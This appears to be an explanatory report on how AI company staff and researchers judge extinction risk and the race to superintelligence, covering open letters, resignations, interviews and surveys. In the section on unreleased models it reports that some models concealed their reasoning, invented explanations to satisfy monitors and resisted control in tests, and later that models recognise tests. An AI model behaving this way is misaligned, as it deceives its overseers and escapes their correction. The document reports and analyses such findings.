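Many bosses signed the letter, including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Some added comments that went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence,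 warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

Signing such a letter used to be riskier. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns about risk, and to give them an anonymous way to do so. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. In 2026, an Anthropic employee could sign below the name of the company's chief executive. So the newer letter is better evidence that the concern is common, but weaker evidence of how strongly each signer holds it. We also don't know what share of each company's staff signed, or why the others didn't.

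The signatories are well placed to know whether competition affects decisions inside their companies. But the pressure they describe also gives their employers a convenient excuse. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate the extent to which this is purely a coordination problem and could simply stop, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

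### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports his view that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply internalised the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

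If Coxon is right about Anthropic, understanding the danger isn't enough to make a company slow down. But his evidence is more limited than his conclusion. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he didn't claim to have caught anyone breaking a rule. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would later force people to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that he thought the safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure on it. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore mostly about the decision to build such systems at all under these conditions.

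He had little to gain financially. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he still holds shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

Evan Hubinger, writing in support of Coxon, added that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. He estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within "the next decade", but newspapers often conflated this with Coxon's remark that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which was only three or four years away. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), for example, gives Hubinger's estimate as a risk for "this decade", although the article itself reports it correctly. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and nobody has published a calculation that would let others check it.

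Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the worry comes from uninformed junior staff. It also makes the companies' conduct harder to explain, since senior employees have the most influence over it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

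Some people stay because they think they can help. In an interview with Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Irving, in the same interview series, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

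Palisade has published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. It found people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something to say. Palisade admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews help explain why worried people stay, but they can't be used to estimate how many people are worried.

### The report on unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed people, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some models had concealed how they reached their answers or invented explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and in some tests the systems had been difficult or impossible to control.

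Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*). Recursive self-improvement would begin with in-house use, so that option is less cautious than it sounds. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when it was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

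Outsiders can't check the account, because they don't know which models the sources meant or whether the sources had run the tests themselves. Still, it fits OpenAI's public statements that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Some sources also feared that executives would put profits before safety, which is a prediction rather than a report of something that had happened.

### Doubters and defenders

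Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the extinction claims. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* also quotes Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, who says a lethal design for a virus isn't enough. The parts have to be put together in the right order and at the right temperature, and if one is out of place the whole thing collapses. He adds that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

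Xing's argument is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI system designs a plague and releases it almost at once. But it covers only one route to disaster, and a system that acted more slowly could get people to do the laboratory work. Khlaaf is right that a figure like 10% isn't based on an experiment, but some of the claims behind it can be tested. Researchers have found, for example, that some models recognise tests or conceal their reasoning.

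AI systems can already propose and test changes to their own code, but in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman denies that this alone demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. If he is right to doubt that acceleration, a race is less dangerous, but winning it is also less valuable, since the case for a lasting advantage usually depends on the same acceleration.

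Other critics think Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits large companies. Employees who hold shares have an interest in making their technology sound like the most powerful in the world, but also in not frightening regulators and customers. In premarket trading on the day of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time. The fall could have had other causes, but if the critics were right, we would expect the shares to have risen.

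It's much harder to find employees who argue publicly that racing is justified, though there must be some. Coxon said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead at Anthropic. The colleagues he had in mind presumably thought their concern was prudent. People who are content with their employer's course have little reason to resign or write about it, so public testimony probably makes employees of AI companies seem more worried than they are.

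### What researchers answer in surveys

Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking people who didn't volunteer an opinion. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face attack.

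| Survey taken in | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of a very bad outcome | Machines have an even chance of beating people at every task by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

In the first two surveys, the very bad outcome in the table is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In the last two, it is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The newer wording also covers a future in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control, so headlines that call the figure a chance of extinction are wrong.

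The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed less, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when a few of them change their minds. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question in 2024 gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

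Researchers also disagree widely, so a median of 5% or 10% doesn't represent a consensus. In 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares them with chatbots' answers.

Researchers agree more on safety research. In the latest survey, 72% wanted society to give it more or much more priority, compared with 70% in 2023 and just under half in 2016, so most of the change came before the present race. But they are split on speed. 34% said a faster pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said a slower one and 29% said the current one. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year.

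Because 72% and 63% add up to 135%, at least 35% of researchers want more safety research without slower progress. Most company leaders take a similar position, saying they can work on safety without slowing down. A third of researchers want faster progress, so support for acceleration isn't confined to companies with a commercial interest in it.

AI Impacts has never asked whether a developer should solve alignment before or after reaching AGI. The closest question is in its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Most respondents considered alignment an important problem and harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Respondents could hold this view without thinking that a company can safely build AGI before solving alignment, although someone who wants to leave alignment until later could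 cite it as support.

### Who answers

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey didn't reply. If none of them would have given a figure of 10% or more, only about 4% of everyone invited would give one that high. The true share is surely far higher, but how much higher depends on whether those who didn't reply resemble those who did. A commenter on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected that they don't, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

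AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly convincing reply to the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few unconcerned people can have dropped out at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else, so safety enthusiasts alone can't have produced that result. This check is worth repeating on the 2024 answers, since the response rate has fallen and the median has risen.

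Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered a similar question, and their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). People who sign letters and give interviews about AI risk are self-selected in much the same way.

The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few people from frontier developers, because those companies publish less than they used to. This matters for questions about the race, since the missing people know the most about unreleased models and have the most money at stake. We can't tell which way their answers would move the results.

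The way a survey asks about risk also affects the answer. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked to answer in their own words, though only about 4% of those invited replied. The result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

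### Newer surveys about the race

Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, after Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's second pause. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and about 64% considered it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same survey but reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, presumably because it includes those who wanted to stop altogether. Because the sample was small and the question was different, we can't tell whether support for slowing down has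 grown since 2024.

A larger panel considered the race dangerous in itself. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. They placed competitive dynamics among the five likely to do the most severe harm within five years. They gave most of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but the study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so these figures don't measure the risk of extinction.

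The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners and policymakers more directly about the trade-off between winning and safety. Most thought that the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI (Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026)). "At or above" includes people who think the race is just about worth the risk, so those who think it isn't may be a smaller majority than the result suggests, or not a majority at all. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey. Even so, the respondents' profession gives them strong reasons to want the United States to win, and many of them had doubts about the risk.
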